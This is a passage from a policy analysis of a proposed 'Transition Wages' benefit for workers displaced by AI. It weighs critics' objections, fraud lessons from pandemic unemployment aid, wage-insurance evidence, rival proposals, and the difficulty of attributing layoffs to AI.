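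That view alone does not explain why the benefit should depend on whether AI caused the job loss. A worker whose factory closes because of foreign competition may be just as blameless and need retraining just as much. Supporters who want a benefit only for workers displaced by technology need another reason, such as that those who profit from AI owe something to the people it replaces. The civil rights leader Al Sharpton makes that argument in his endorsement of Senator Mark Kelly's bill.

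Jacob Leibenluft, a fellow at Equitable Growth who has studied Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), makes a more practical argument. He told The New York Times that TAA's failure had lasting effects on public support for free trade as well as on workers. He thinks a stronger safety net could ease public anxiety about AI and help preserve social cohesion, though this would be hard to test.

Polling suggests that the proposal's general aim of protecting workers is popular. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said protecting American workers should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans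 think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half gave promoting technological innovation the same priority.

However, a respondent might have taken "protecting workers" to mean paid retraining, limits on layoffs or slower development of AI, which 64 percent thought was moving too fast. The result also gives Wyden's party little advantage. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither.

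A Milken-Harris poll from May 2026 comes closer to the design of Transition Wages. A Fortune article on it (2026) describes workers as wanting help with the transition, "not a check to sit it out". That fits a payment tied to training better than an unconditional one. But one of the proposals these workers supported was wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The bookkeeper could collect it only by taking a job like the $800-a-week one, which Transition Wages would let her turn down.

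## The case against a new benefit

Critics of programs like Transition Wages doubt that workers or the economy gain when public money lets workers turn down jobs. Blake's article on the October draft quotes no Republican or employer. The fullest objection to Wyden's plans is a New York Post op-ed, *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears*, published in May 2026, five months before the draft. It was written by a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative research organization.

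Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute oppose the whole range of proposed responses to AI, from training programs and unemployment assistance to a guaranteed minimum income. They make their case in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, a Wall Street Journal essay.

In *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?*, an AEI article published after the draft came out, Weidinger (2026) points out that voters considered 47 ballot measures on data centers this year, most of them to restrict construction. Wyden's proposed tax on data centers will raise less if communities keep them out.

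### Job losses that have not happened

The AEI scholar calls the extent of AI job losses "unknown" and notes that unemployment is historically low. On this view, Congress should be cautious about creating programs, and Democrats are using fear of AI to get the larger federal government they already wanted. The draft's history lends this some support, since Transition Wages are new but much of the rest follows a 2025 bill about preparing for recessions.

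Kevin Thompson, the chief executive of the financial firm 9i Capital Group, is sympathetic to the proposal but doubts that AI has changed much so far. He told Blake that taxes on data centers could help displaced workers, but that the evidence for AI's productivity gains is still largely anecdotal and that he expects AI to be mildly good for the job market.

Americans in the 1960s, like Americans now, worried about automation while unemployment was low. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, suggests that today's worriers might learn from that decade, which ended with unemployment below 4 percent. A program designed in 1965 for mass unemployment caused by machines would have addressed a problem that did not occur.

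AI may also change jobs more often than it eliminates them, as experts told Roll Call in *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). A bookkeeper whose firm buys accounting software might stay on to check the software's entries. She would need training at work, and a benefit for people without jobs would not help her. A Republican and a Democratic senator want the government to collect better data on such changes, and opponents of the benefit could reasonably argue that this is the right first step.

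The AEI scholar would also merge some existing safety-net programs before creating another. The federal government already spends $1.2 trillion a year on more than 90 programs for people with low incomes. However, many displaced workers would not qualify for these programs. A software developer with savings and a working husband might lose a job that paid $3,000 a week and still have too much money to qualify for most of them.

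Supporters reply that waiting is risky too. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, says that overreacting could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without help to move into new jobs. Low unemployment today shows that mass displacement has not happened yet, but it doesn't rule it out later. The lesson of the 1960s is also uncertain because each machine of that time could do only a narrow range of tasks, while a single AI system can now do parts of many different office jobs.

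The rules, staff and computer systems for a new benefit would cost money even if hardly anyone applied, though spending on the payments would at least rise and fall with the number of displaced workers claiming them.

### Benefits that keep people out of work

Solon and Gramm start from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of "creative destruction", in which new technology eliminates jobs and makes some investments unprofitable, freeing workers and capital to produce something more valuable. The economy gains only once they have moved, so anything that slows the move reduces the gain. Solon and Gramm partly credit America's high living standards to how efficiently its workers and capital have moved in the past, and they fear new safety nets could idle millions of workers.

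Under the usual formula today, the bookkeeper who used to earn $1,200 a week would get $600 a week in benefits, so taking the $800 job would raise her weekly income by $200. Under Title I she would get $900 if her state's maximum benefit allowed it, and taking the job would lower her weekly income by $100. If Transition Wages continued at the same rate, that would remain true for another 26 weeks.

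She would also have lighter obligations than other claimants. If Transition Wages followed the existing rules on approved training, she could turn down the $800 job without penalty during her course.

If 100,000 displaced workers each stayed out of work 26 weeks longer than they otherwise would have, the economy would lose 50,000 years of work. The government would pay for the benefits while collecting less tax on wages.

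Supporters would answer that workers who are retraining are not idle. Solon and Gramm themselves want displaced workers to move into "higher and better uses", and a bookkeeper who takes the first job she finds may not end up in one. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much longer people stay out of work when benefits last longer and whether they eventually find better jobs, both of which economists have measured.

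### The record of government training

According to Solon and Gramm, earlier efforts to help workers move to new jobs did little for them and raised costs for society. If they are right, the training requirement does not answer the previous objection to Transition Wages, because the bookkeeper would spend 26 weeks out of work and come back with nothing new to offer employers.

Agencies that approve training courses have to judge which occupations will be hiring when students finish, which was already hard and which AI makes harder. A state that steered displaced workers into programming a few years ago would have sent them toward the industry where AI-related job cuts have been most common. Agencies could make the same mistake with occupations that look safe today.

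Paying people only while they train could also distort what they study. Someone who needs an eight-week course might choose a 26-week one to keep the payments longer. Schools would have a reason to offer such courses for the tuition, whether or not employers valued them.

Supporters blame the disappointing results of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) partly on limited funding and strict eligibility rules. They could also point out that Transition Wages would pay workers rather than schools, which would give workers some choice about which course to take. Neither argument shows that training works. Researchers can show that only by comparing people who trained with similar people who did not.

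Not all opponents reject public money for retraining. Instead of new federal benefits, the AEI scholar proposes a grant that states could spend on retraining, among other things. The scholar objects mainly to an open-ended federal program, which would add to the national debt and, in the scholar's view, give states less reason to guard against waste.

### How the pandemic program lost so much money

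The AEI scholar's main objection is fraud. In 2020 and 2021, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance paid people who did not qualify for regular benefits, such as the self-employed. Wyden wrote that program, and the scholar accuses him of using AI as a reason to create a permanent version.

Regular unemployment insurance has two checks that PUA lacked. Employers report their workers' wages to the state every quarter, so the state can look up what a claimant earned. It can also ask the former employer why the claimant left. A freelance illustrator has no employer to confirm either fact.

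PUA therefore relied at first on applicants' own statements. They certified that COVID-19 had put them out of work, and they needed proof of income only if they wanted more than the minimum payment. A thief with someone else's name and Social Security number could make the same statements. While the $600 supplement lasted, even a minimum claim paid more than $600 a week.

In August 2023 the Labor Department put the improper payment rate for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance at 36 percent. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, thinks even this figure understates what taxpayers lost. But an improper payment is any payment the government should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, so the figure covers honest mistakes as well as fraud.

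The New York Post op-ed also gives figures from three states. They are easy to misread because each measures something different.

| State | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 50% | Share of PUA checks that identity thieves stole, according to an audit |
| Colorado | 75% | Share of claims that were fraudulent |
| California | 95% | Share of confirmed unemployment fraud that involved PUA |

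The Illinois figure is the most direct measure of theft. Colorado's counts claims rather than dollars, and a state loses no money on a false claim it catches before paying. California's shows that PUA attracted far more fraud than other unemployment benefits did, but not how much of PUA's money went to criminals, because it is PUA's share of confirmed fraud cases (95 percent) and doesn't depend on how many people the program paid.

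The AEI scholar estimates that the temporary federal unemployment programs together lost more than $200 billion to fraud and other improper payments, and that very little of it was recovered. Robert Asaro-Angelo, New Jersey's labor commissioner, told Congress in 2023 that PUA had been a "perfect recipe for fraud" and advised it never to pass such a program again.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, nine months after creating the program. Applicants then had to submit proof that they had been working or about to start a job, and states had to verify their identities. In 2023 the Labor Department began offering states identity checks through Login.gov, the federal sign-in service, or in person at post offices. Weidinger wants agencies to be able to check claims against one another's data, in both permanent programs and those Congress creates for a recession.

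Identity checks would catch a thief who uses the illustrator's name, but not the illustrator herself if she claimed to have lost clients while still working for them. What Congress should learn from PUA depends on what caused most of the losses. A permanent program could avoid losses caused by haste, because states would have more time to build it, but it would have the same weakness as PUA if the losses came from the lack of records on self-employed people.

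### Which parts of the draft are open to fraud?

The AEI scholar was attacking payments to people outside regular unemployment insurance. In the October draft, that description fits the jobseeker's allowance in Title IV much better than Transition Wages in Title III. A state could ask a gig driver for a tax return, but the return would show what he earned last year, not whether he stopped driving last week. The allowance's appeal to criminals would depend partly on its size, which Wyden's announcement does not give.

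Transition Wages would be harder to steal if workers had to draw regular benefits first. The state would already have checked their wages and asked their employers why they left, and the school could confirm their attendance. Freelancers would not have gone through the state's checks, so admitting them would bring back PUA's fraud problem.

Even claims by former employees could be false in two ways. An employer who wants to help a departing worker could blame AI for an ordinary layoff. A dishonest school could enroll people who never attend and take a share of their payments, which could reach $23,400 per student.

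The objection also applies to Title I, although the AEI scholar does not make this point. Higher and longer regular benefits would make each false claim worth more. In Florida, a thief who can now collect at most $3,300 in regular benefits under a stolen name could collect at least $7,150.

Supporters of the draft do not defend how the pandemic programs ran. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), from Senator Bennet's office, calls the emergency programs vital but says they "did nothing to fix the underlying problems" of the system. Supporters want to cover excluded workers permanently and in advance. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Rebecca Dixon of NELP praised the 2025 bill's jobseeker's allowance as a way to be better prepared for the next recession.

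In July 2024, Wyden and Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who now chairs the Finance Committee, introduced a bill with ten other senators to combat unemployment insurance fraud and improve how states run their programs (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden, Crapo Lead Introduction of Bipartisan Bill to Improve Unemployment Insurance*, 2024). In the Congressional Record (2025), a senator describes a bipartisan proposal with similar aims. It would have given prosecutors more time to charge people with pandemic fraud, made better use of data to prevent abuse, and protected people who were overpaid because of someone else's mistake.

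Stricter checks can also shut out honest applicants, such as a laid-off worker who cannot get through an online identity check. In *On the Bipartisan Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework*, NELP welcomed an outline of the Wyden-Crapo bill because it required alternatives to filing online and limited when states could demand money back, though NELP had concerns about other provisions.

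The section headings in the October draft don't mention fraud, identity checks or overpayments. The sponsors may have put such rules inside the sections on Transition Wages and the jobseeker's allowance, or they could pair the draft with a new version of the Wyden-Crapo bill.

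## The case for helping displaced workers in a different way

Transition Wages would go only to workers who lost their jobs because of technology and who retrain. Many people who favor public help would drop one or both of these conditions. Some want better benefits for everyone who loses a job. Others would supplement the pay of people who take lower-paid jobs, or expand support only as unemployment rises.

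The differences are easiest to see in an example. A worker loses a job that paid $1,500 a week and spends 13 weeks looking for another like it. She then has 13 weeks of regular benefits left, and can either start a full-time job at $1,000 a week or take a six-month course. Her benefit is $900 a week, which is what Title I of the Wyden draft would pay her in a state where the average wage is $1,350.

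### Better benefits for everyone

Two days before the Wyden draft came out, the Economic Policy Institute, a research organization close to the labor movement, published *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*. The brief, by Mary Beech, argues for stronger unemployment insurance regardless of why workers lost their jobs, with higher and longer-lasting benefits and wider, more uniform eligibility.

Beech also says a separate program for AI would be difficult because Congress would have to decide who qualifies and provide enough money, and might later fail to renew it. TAA ended that way in 2022. Regular benefits are part of permanent law, so they don't need to be renewed.

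*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist's article in The Argument, objects that nobody can predict which workers will need help. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had subsidized new careers for radiologists, it would have spent money on people who didn't need help.

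Even job losses that have already happened can be hard to attribute to AI. Researchers at Harvard and Stanford found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. But the fall began right after ChatGPT's release, before companies had worked out how to use it, so the economist suspects the wider economy may be responsible. The article concludes that "we don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders."

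The radiologist example is a better argument against subsidies for a named occupation than against Transition Wages, because a radiologist who still had a job could not claim Transition Wages, however bad the forecasts were. The doubt about young workers is a stronger objection to Wyden's design, because a state agency would face the same doubt about each claimant.

The Argument also cites evidence that supports special help. When automation eliminated telephone operators' jobs, later generations entered other professions, but the operators working at the time suffered. If AI eliminates bookkeepers' jobs, an ordinary spell of benefits may not be enough for those now in the occupation. The article says unemployment insurance needs repair but does not say how many weeks benefits should last.

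With only 26 weeks of regular benefits, the $1,500 worker would have $900 a week for the first half of her course and no income for the second half. If Congress gave everyone another 26 weeks, she could finish it without having to prove that AI took her job. She would get the same money if she kept looking for work and never enrolled. The total cost would be higher because the government would be paying for extra weeks for many people who could return to their old occupation.

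Titles I and II of the Wyden draft already contain much of what Beech and The Argument want.

### Topping up a lower wage

Wage insurance, the temporary top-up for displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs, pays nothing until the worker starts the new job.

Robert Litan, an economist long associated with the Brookings Institution, helped develop the idea of wage insurance in the 1980s. In *Wage insurance* (2015) he presented it as a policy both parties could support. He argued in a Brookings release for the paper that technological change leaves many laid-off workers with no chance of returning to their old jobs or matching their old pay. Wage insurance, he argued, would get them back to work quickly and soften the loss. He recommended it to Republicans as "targeted and inexpensive".

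Litan returned to the problem in 2026 with *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which describes a strategy for protecting workers from disruption by AI and gives its costs.

*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), written for the center-left research organization Third Way, proposes federal wage insurance for older workers. Its example is a 56-year-old who loses a job to automation and can find only lower-paid work. Retraining may never restore that worker's income, because the worker has fewer years left to benefit from it.

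Third Way's wage insurance would cover people who take a pay cut "due to AI disruption", so agencies would still have to decide what caused the job loss. The age limit would also exclude many of the technology workers who have lost jobs to AI so far. Horwitz and Moller also want changes that would apply to younger workers: a national minimum for unemployment benefits, automatic extensions when layoffs rise, more apprenticeships, and better job centers. Taxes on investment income would pay for the plan.

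Suppose the worker who earned $1,500 a week is old enough to qualify for wage insurance, and that it pays half the gap between her old and new wages for two years. If she takes the job paying $1,000 a week, she gets an extra $250 a week. The table shows her income over the next six months under three designs, before tax and without subtracting the cost of the course.

| Design | If she takes the job | If she takes the course | Income she gives up by studying |
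|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks of regular benefits for everyone | $26,000 | $11,700 | $14,300 |
| Regular benefits plus Transition Wages | $26,000 | $23,400 | $2,600 |
| Regular benefits plus wage insurance | $32,500 | $11,700 | $20,800 |

If the course led to a job at $1,200 a week, she would earn $200 a week more than in the job she turned down. With Transition Wages, that raise would make up for her lost income in 13 weeks. With regular benefits alone, it would take nearly a year and a half. Transition Wages therefore make even a moderately useful course attractive to her. But a course that did nothing for her wages would also cost her only $2,600 in lost income, while the government would have paid $23,400 for it.

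Wage insurance gives her the strongest reason to take the job. Over two years it could pay her $26,000, or less if the program limited the total. But each extra dollar she earned would reduce her payment by 50 cents, giving her less reason to wait for a better offer. Wage insurance also does nothing for someone who cannot find a job.

### The evidence from trade-displaced workers

TAA provided a good test of wage insurance because its rules changed at age 50. Younger workers could get longer unemployment benefits if they trained, much as workers could under Transition Wages. Workers aged 50 or older could instead choose wage insurance, which paid up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years and did not require training.

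*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with workers who lost them just after. The two groups should differ very little except in their eligibility for wage insurance, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 is likely to come from the program. Simply comparing people who collected wage insurance with people who did not would mislead, because only workers whose pay had fallen could collect it. The study used records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

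Other programs also change their rules at 50. Disability insurance, for example, becomes easier to get, which can draw people out of work and make wage insurance look less effective than it is. To correct for this, the economists measured the change at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions the Labor Department had denied, and subtracted it. They found that eligibility for wage insurance had the following effects.

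| Outcome | Effect of eligibility |
|---|---|
| Chance of having a job, first two years | 8 to 17 percentage points higher |
| Chance of having a job, after four years | No difference |
| First spell out of work | About three months shorter |
| Total time out of work over four years | About 16 weeks less |
| Earnings over four years | Over $18,000 higher |

The gain in earnings, not counting the wage insurance payments themselves, was 26 percent of the $68,630 that workers just too young to qualify earned over the four years. Most of the gain came from people returning to work sooner.

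Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the program pushed people into bad jobs. Eligible workers did not end up with lower wages, and their new employers were similar in age and size to those of ineligible workers. The effects were similar for men and women, across education levels, and in places with high and low unemployment.

Wage insurance did not help people move into growing industries, as some of its supporters had hoped. Most workers in the study changed industry, but those eligible for wage insurance were no more likely to do so. A bookkeeper who quickly accepts another bookkeeping job at lower pay may soon lose that one to AI too. Training for a different occupation might protect her better, if it leads to a job.

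The three economists report in *Wage Insurance* (2024), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, that the program more than paid for itself because workers collected less in unemployment benefits and paid more tax on their higher earnings. The calculation includes people who went back to work sooner but never collected a wage insurance payment.

A more generous program might not do as well. If wage insurance led the worker who had earned $1,500 a week to start the $1,000-a-week job three months sooner, the government would save $11,700 in benefits and collect some tax on $13,000 of wages. But it could then owe her up to $26,000 in wage insurance. Whether a program for well-paid workers broke even would depend on any limit on payments and on how many people went back to work sooner without collecting much.

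According to Liberty Street Economics, employers might also lower their wage offers if a program covered many more workers, because they would know that some applicants had a subsidy. Part of the money would then go to employers.

The study also measures the effect of adding wage insurance to TAA, since workers over 50 could still choose training and longer benefits. It doesn't show what would happen if wage insurance replaced those options. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and found that wage insurance raised employment in the short run. But its results suggest that TAA training and wage insurance may have had similar effects on employment and earnings in the long run.

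Trials abroad produced weaker results, perhaps because the rules discouraged people from taking part. In five Canadian cities, researchers offered a random sample of workers 75 percent of the wage gap for two years. The effects were modest, but participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. Germany offered workers aged 50 or over half the gap in the first year and 30 percent in the second. They had to apply before starting the new job, and few did. In one study, telling eligible workers about the program raised awareness of it but hardly increased participation.

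Hyman and colleagues also compare wage insurance with reemployment bonuses, which pay a fixed sum to people who find a job quickly and keep it. In American experiments, bonuses raised employment by much less than TAA wage insurance did. But the bonuses were only about a tenth as large, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a bigger bonus would do.

TAA wage insurance has better evidence behind it than an untested benefit could have, but that evidence comes from workers around age 50. They had less education than the average displaced worker and had been with their employers longer. A 30-year-old programmer has more to gain from a new occupation, because a raise could last for decades.

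### Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, a month before the Wyden draft. It had no co-sponsors at the time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Kelly's press release, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), describes a federal trust fund for workers, job seekers and communities. New taxes on large technology companies would fund it.

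The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to repay over time. A council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee it. The money could go to three main purposes:

- higher unemployment benefits, worth at least 75 percent of former wages for 26 weeks
- paid work that prepares people for jobs that depend on human judgment, trust, physical presence or personal relationships
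- support for entrepreneurs and small businesses

Kelly would therefore raise the weekly benefit, while Transition Wages would add weeks. Roll Call reports no extra weeks in Kelly's bill for people who retrain. If the bill set no maximum, the $1,500 worker would get $1,125 a week, or $14,625 over her remaining 13 weeks. That would support her better than the Wyden draft during the first half of the course, but she would have no benefits during the second half. The benefit would also be $125 a week more than the job on offer pays, which would give her a reason to turn the job down until her benefits ran out.

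Paid work could solve the problem of the second half. If she trained on the job as a care worker, for example, she would earn a wage while she learned and would not need extra weeks of benefits. But an employer or public agency would first have to create a position for her, while Transition Wages could pay anyone who qualified and found an approved course.

Gene Sperling, who was an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, says that more national service jobs could also give entry-level workers experience and judgment. His comment appears in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements from Kelly's office. Unlike higher benefits or Transition Wages, a paid service job would help recent graduates who don't qualify for unemployment benefits.

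The fund's initial $30 billion is substantial but would not last through mass unemployment. For a worker who earned $1,500 a week, raising the benefit from the usual $750 a week to $1,125 for 26 weeks would cost $9,750. The $30 billion would cover about three million such workers if none of it went to jobs or small businesses.

### If far more people lose their jobs

Equitable Growth supports better unemployment insurance but doubts that it would be enough if the kinds of jobs available changed greatly, because insurance does not teach new skills or create jobs in places that have lost them.

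AI could put people with similar skills out of work in several industries at once. Workers in logistics, for example, would then compete with one another for the remaining jobs and would take longer to find one. During the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, many people used up their benefits before they found work, even though Congress had added weeks. Their income and spending then dropped sharply unless they could get other public help.

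Equitable Growth concludes that the country would also need retraining programs and other policies. This view is closer to Wyden's than The Argument's is, but it does not settle whether help should depend on AI having caused the job loss.

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (June 2026) sets out three levels of response, to be chosen mainly by the unemployment rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, may itself contribute to job losses and would be subject to any taxes or rules that follow.

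| Unemployment rate | Measures include |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, training grants tied to employers, and tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles |
| About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits, monthly payments for people who have used them up, and extra support in the hardest-hit industries |
| Above past peaks | Longer benefits, larger wage insurance, and new ways to share the income from AI |

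In Anthropic's framework, the support for hard-hit industries is closest to Transition Wages because it could include longer income support and subsidized retraining. Anthropic would have it ready in case unemployment reaches about 10 percent. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, and at that level the framework favors wage insurance and short courses connected to specific employers.

Waiting for high unemployment before giving more help saves money, but it could leave out the workers Wyden wants to help, because the national rate can stay low while a few occupations shrink. Anthropic recognizes this and wants governments to also watch wages, underemployment and the number of people in the labor force, but it does not say what levels should lead to more help.

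If unemployment rose above past peaks, Anthropic would gradually move everyone toward the same basic benefit. Under the Wyden draft's formula, the worker who had earned $1,500 a week would get $900 a week, while someone who had earned $600 would get $450. That difference makes sense for a few months, while both still have rent or mortgage payments based on their old wages. Anthropic thinks it is harder to justify after several years, particularly if neither can expect to return to their old job.

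Senator Bernie Sanders would give people a share of AI companies' profits whether or not they had lost a job. Roll Call reports that his June bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would give the government half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to taxpayers, and fund education, health care and housing. Workers would not have to prove that AI had displaced them. But a displaced worker would receive the same dividend as someone who was still employed, so the dividend would have to be very large to replace a lost wage.

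The designs can also be combined. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu 2025) proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, the emphasis would shift to a guaranteed income.

Combining Transition Wages with wage insurance would give the worker who used to earn $1,500 a week $32,500 over six months if she took the job and $23,400 if she took the course. Studying would cost her $9,100 in income, compared with $2,600 under Transition Wages alone. She could still afford the course, but she would have more reason to ask whether it was likely to raise her pay.

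## Who would count as displaced by AI

A government agency would have to decide whether an applicant lost their job because of AI before it could pay Transition Wages. The Economic Policy Institute avoids this question by favoring support for people who lose a job "for any reason". A benefit only for workers displaced by AI needs a test that staff can apply within weeks and that employers and workers cannot easily get around.

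### Why the cause of a layoff is hard to establish

AI usually takes over some of a job's tasks before it takes over all of them, so a layoff may come long after the software is introduced and have more than one cause. Suppose a company with ten bookkeepers buys software that does 30 percent of their work, but keeps all ten to clear a backlog. A year later its sales fall by a fifth, and so does the amount of bookkeeping. The company now has enough work for 5.6 bookkeepers, so it keeps six and lays off four. It would have laid off three if sales had held steady, and two if sales had fallen but it had never bought the software.

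How many of the four AI displaced depends on the legal wording:

- If AI must be the only cause, none of them qualifies, because sales fell too.
- If the layoff must be one that would not have happened without AI, two of them qualify, but nobody can say which two.
- If AI need only have contributed, all four qualify.

AI may displace workers whose employer doesn't use it. A small accounting firm, for example, might lose its clients to a rival that uses AI to charge half as much. The firm would truthfully say it laid off workers because it lost business, and an agency that looked only at the firm's own software would miss AI's role.

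Jobs can disappear without layoffs. A company can go from ten bookkeepers to six by not replacing those who quit or retire. The people it would have hired, many of them recent graduates, miss out on work but cannot show that they lost a job.

Employers know the most about why they cut jobs, but they have reasons not to be candid. When New York first planned to ask them about AI, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that they might be reluctant to admit its role. It also noted that executives and investors expect AI to raise profits. A company with weak sales might therefore tell investors that AI lets it operate with fewer workers, while telling the state that business is slow.

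### What employers have told the states

States already collect notices of large layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, and many states have stricter versions, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. New York's law applies to employers with at least 50 workers and requires 90 days' notice.

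In March 2025, New York became the first state to add a question about automation to its layoff notice form. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology. In nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices, covering almost 28,300 workers. None of the notices cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. If New York had used the answers to decide who could draw Transition Wages, none of those workers would have qualified.

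AI may have caused few large layoffs in New York that year. But National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the form leaves employers room not to report AI's role. Employers may think the question is optional because the state did not amend its layoff law. They may also be unsure whether their software counts as "automation" or whether AI has to be the sole reason. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Some underreporting seems likely, because companies across the country were publicly blaming AI for tens of thousands of job cuts in the same period.

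Other states are now trying firmer rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law on September 30 that will require employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. According to the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, the law covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by the technology and requires employers to list the job functions it will take over. The state would also publish a summary every quarter. The law takes effect in July 2027, so its first figures could arrive shortly before the Wyden draft's January 2028 deadline.

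The California law will still leave many workers uncovered. It keeps the existing size thresholds and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. An earlier, broader version would have covered the displacement of as few as 25 workers in 30 days and required employers to report when they stopped hiring because of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951 (Reyes)*. Reuters (2026) noted that changes too small or gradual to require a notice can still add up to significant displacement. For example, an employer who lays off five people every few months may never have to file a notice.

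Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require public companies and federal agencies to report, within 30 days after each quarter, how many people they had laid off largely because of AI, according to CIO Dive. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026, but Congress has passed neither bill, so there is no data from either.

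A month after the Warner-Hawley bill, another bipartisan group of senators proposed that employers report when AI "was a substantial factor" in a mass layoff, according to Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*. An employer could reasonably give different answers under the two bills. In the bookkeeping example, the software was clearly a substantial factor, but whether the company laid off the four workers "largely" because of it is debatable. GovAI lists the reliability of such judgments among the main open questions about the bills it reviewed.

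Employers are less likely to admit that AI caused a layoff if the admission would cost them money. Mississippi lawmakers considered a tax of up to $10,000 for each position lost to AI, though the bill made little progress. A pending New York bill would entitle workers displaced by AI to 90 days of continued work or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining program.

New Jersey's proposed Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act is very close to Wyden's proposal. It would give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and require employers to give 90 days' notice of larger layoffs due to AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 per affected worker. If the state relied on those notices to decide who gets the extra weeks, workers' eligibility would depend on their employers admitting that AI caused the layoffs, which employers might prefer not to do.

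### How many job losses employers have attributed to AI in 2026

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help their laid-off staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that U.S.-based employers have announced and sorts them by stated reason.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2026 | 87,714 | 22% |
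| May 2026 alone | 38,579 | 40% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The figures for May and the first five months come from eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026) and CME Group (2026). Giella reports the total through November, which is 2.6 times the 54,694 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the same months of 2025.

The count varies widely from month to month. It rose by only 142 in December 2025 but by more than 38,000 in May 2026. AI was the leading reason for cuts in July for the fifth month in a row, but employers announced only 33,429 cuts of all kinds that month, the fewest in two years, according to the firm's *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). After three quiet months, AI was again a major reason in November, when consumer products makers and insurers cited it, as did technology companies.

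Even the 2026 total of job cuts attributed to AI is small compared with normal labor market turnover. One unusually quiet week in late 2026 brought 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefits, more than the job cuts employers had attributed to AI in eleven months. At that weekly rate, those eleven months would have brought about 8.6 million new claims, and the AI cuts would equal less than 2 percent of them.

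The true share could be higher or lower. Challenger counts what employers announce, and some will have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. CME Group advises caution because the count does not separate layoffs planned soon from those planned for later. But the count also misses layoffs at small employers that don't announce them, freelancers who lose clients, and graduates who aren't hired. It also cannot show how many bookkeepers lost work because their firm's rival used AI.

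Economists can compare occupations or industries that are more and less exposed to AI, rather than rely on employers' word. MultiState cites research finding that unemployment had risen in some highly exposed industries, such as finance and technology, and among younger workers. But factors other than AI can hurt the same groups at the same time, as may have happened to the young workers in the Harvard and Stanford research.

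Such comparisons could eventually give a good estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated, but they could not show which workers held those jobs. Even if a study established that AI caused half of the layoffs among bookkeepers, a state agency would still not know whether to approve a particular bookkeeper's claim.

Forecasts are even less useful for deciding claims. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders published a projection that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. His staff produced it by asking ChatGPT to assess job descriptions, according to Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student.

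### How Trade Adjustment Assistance decided who qualified

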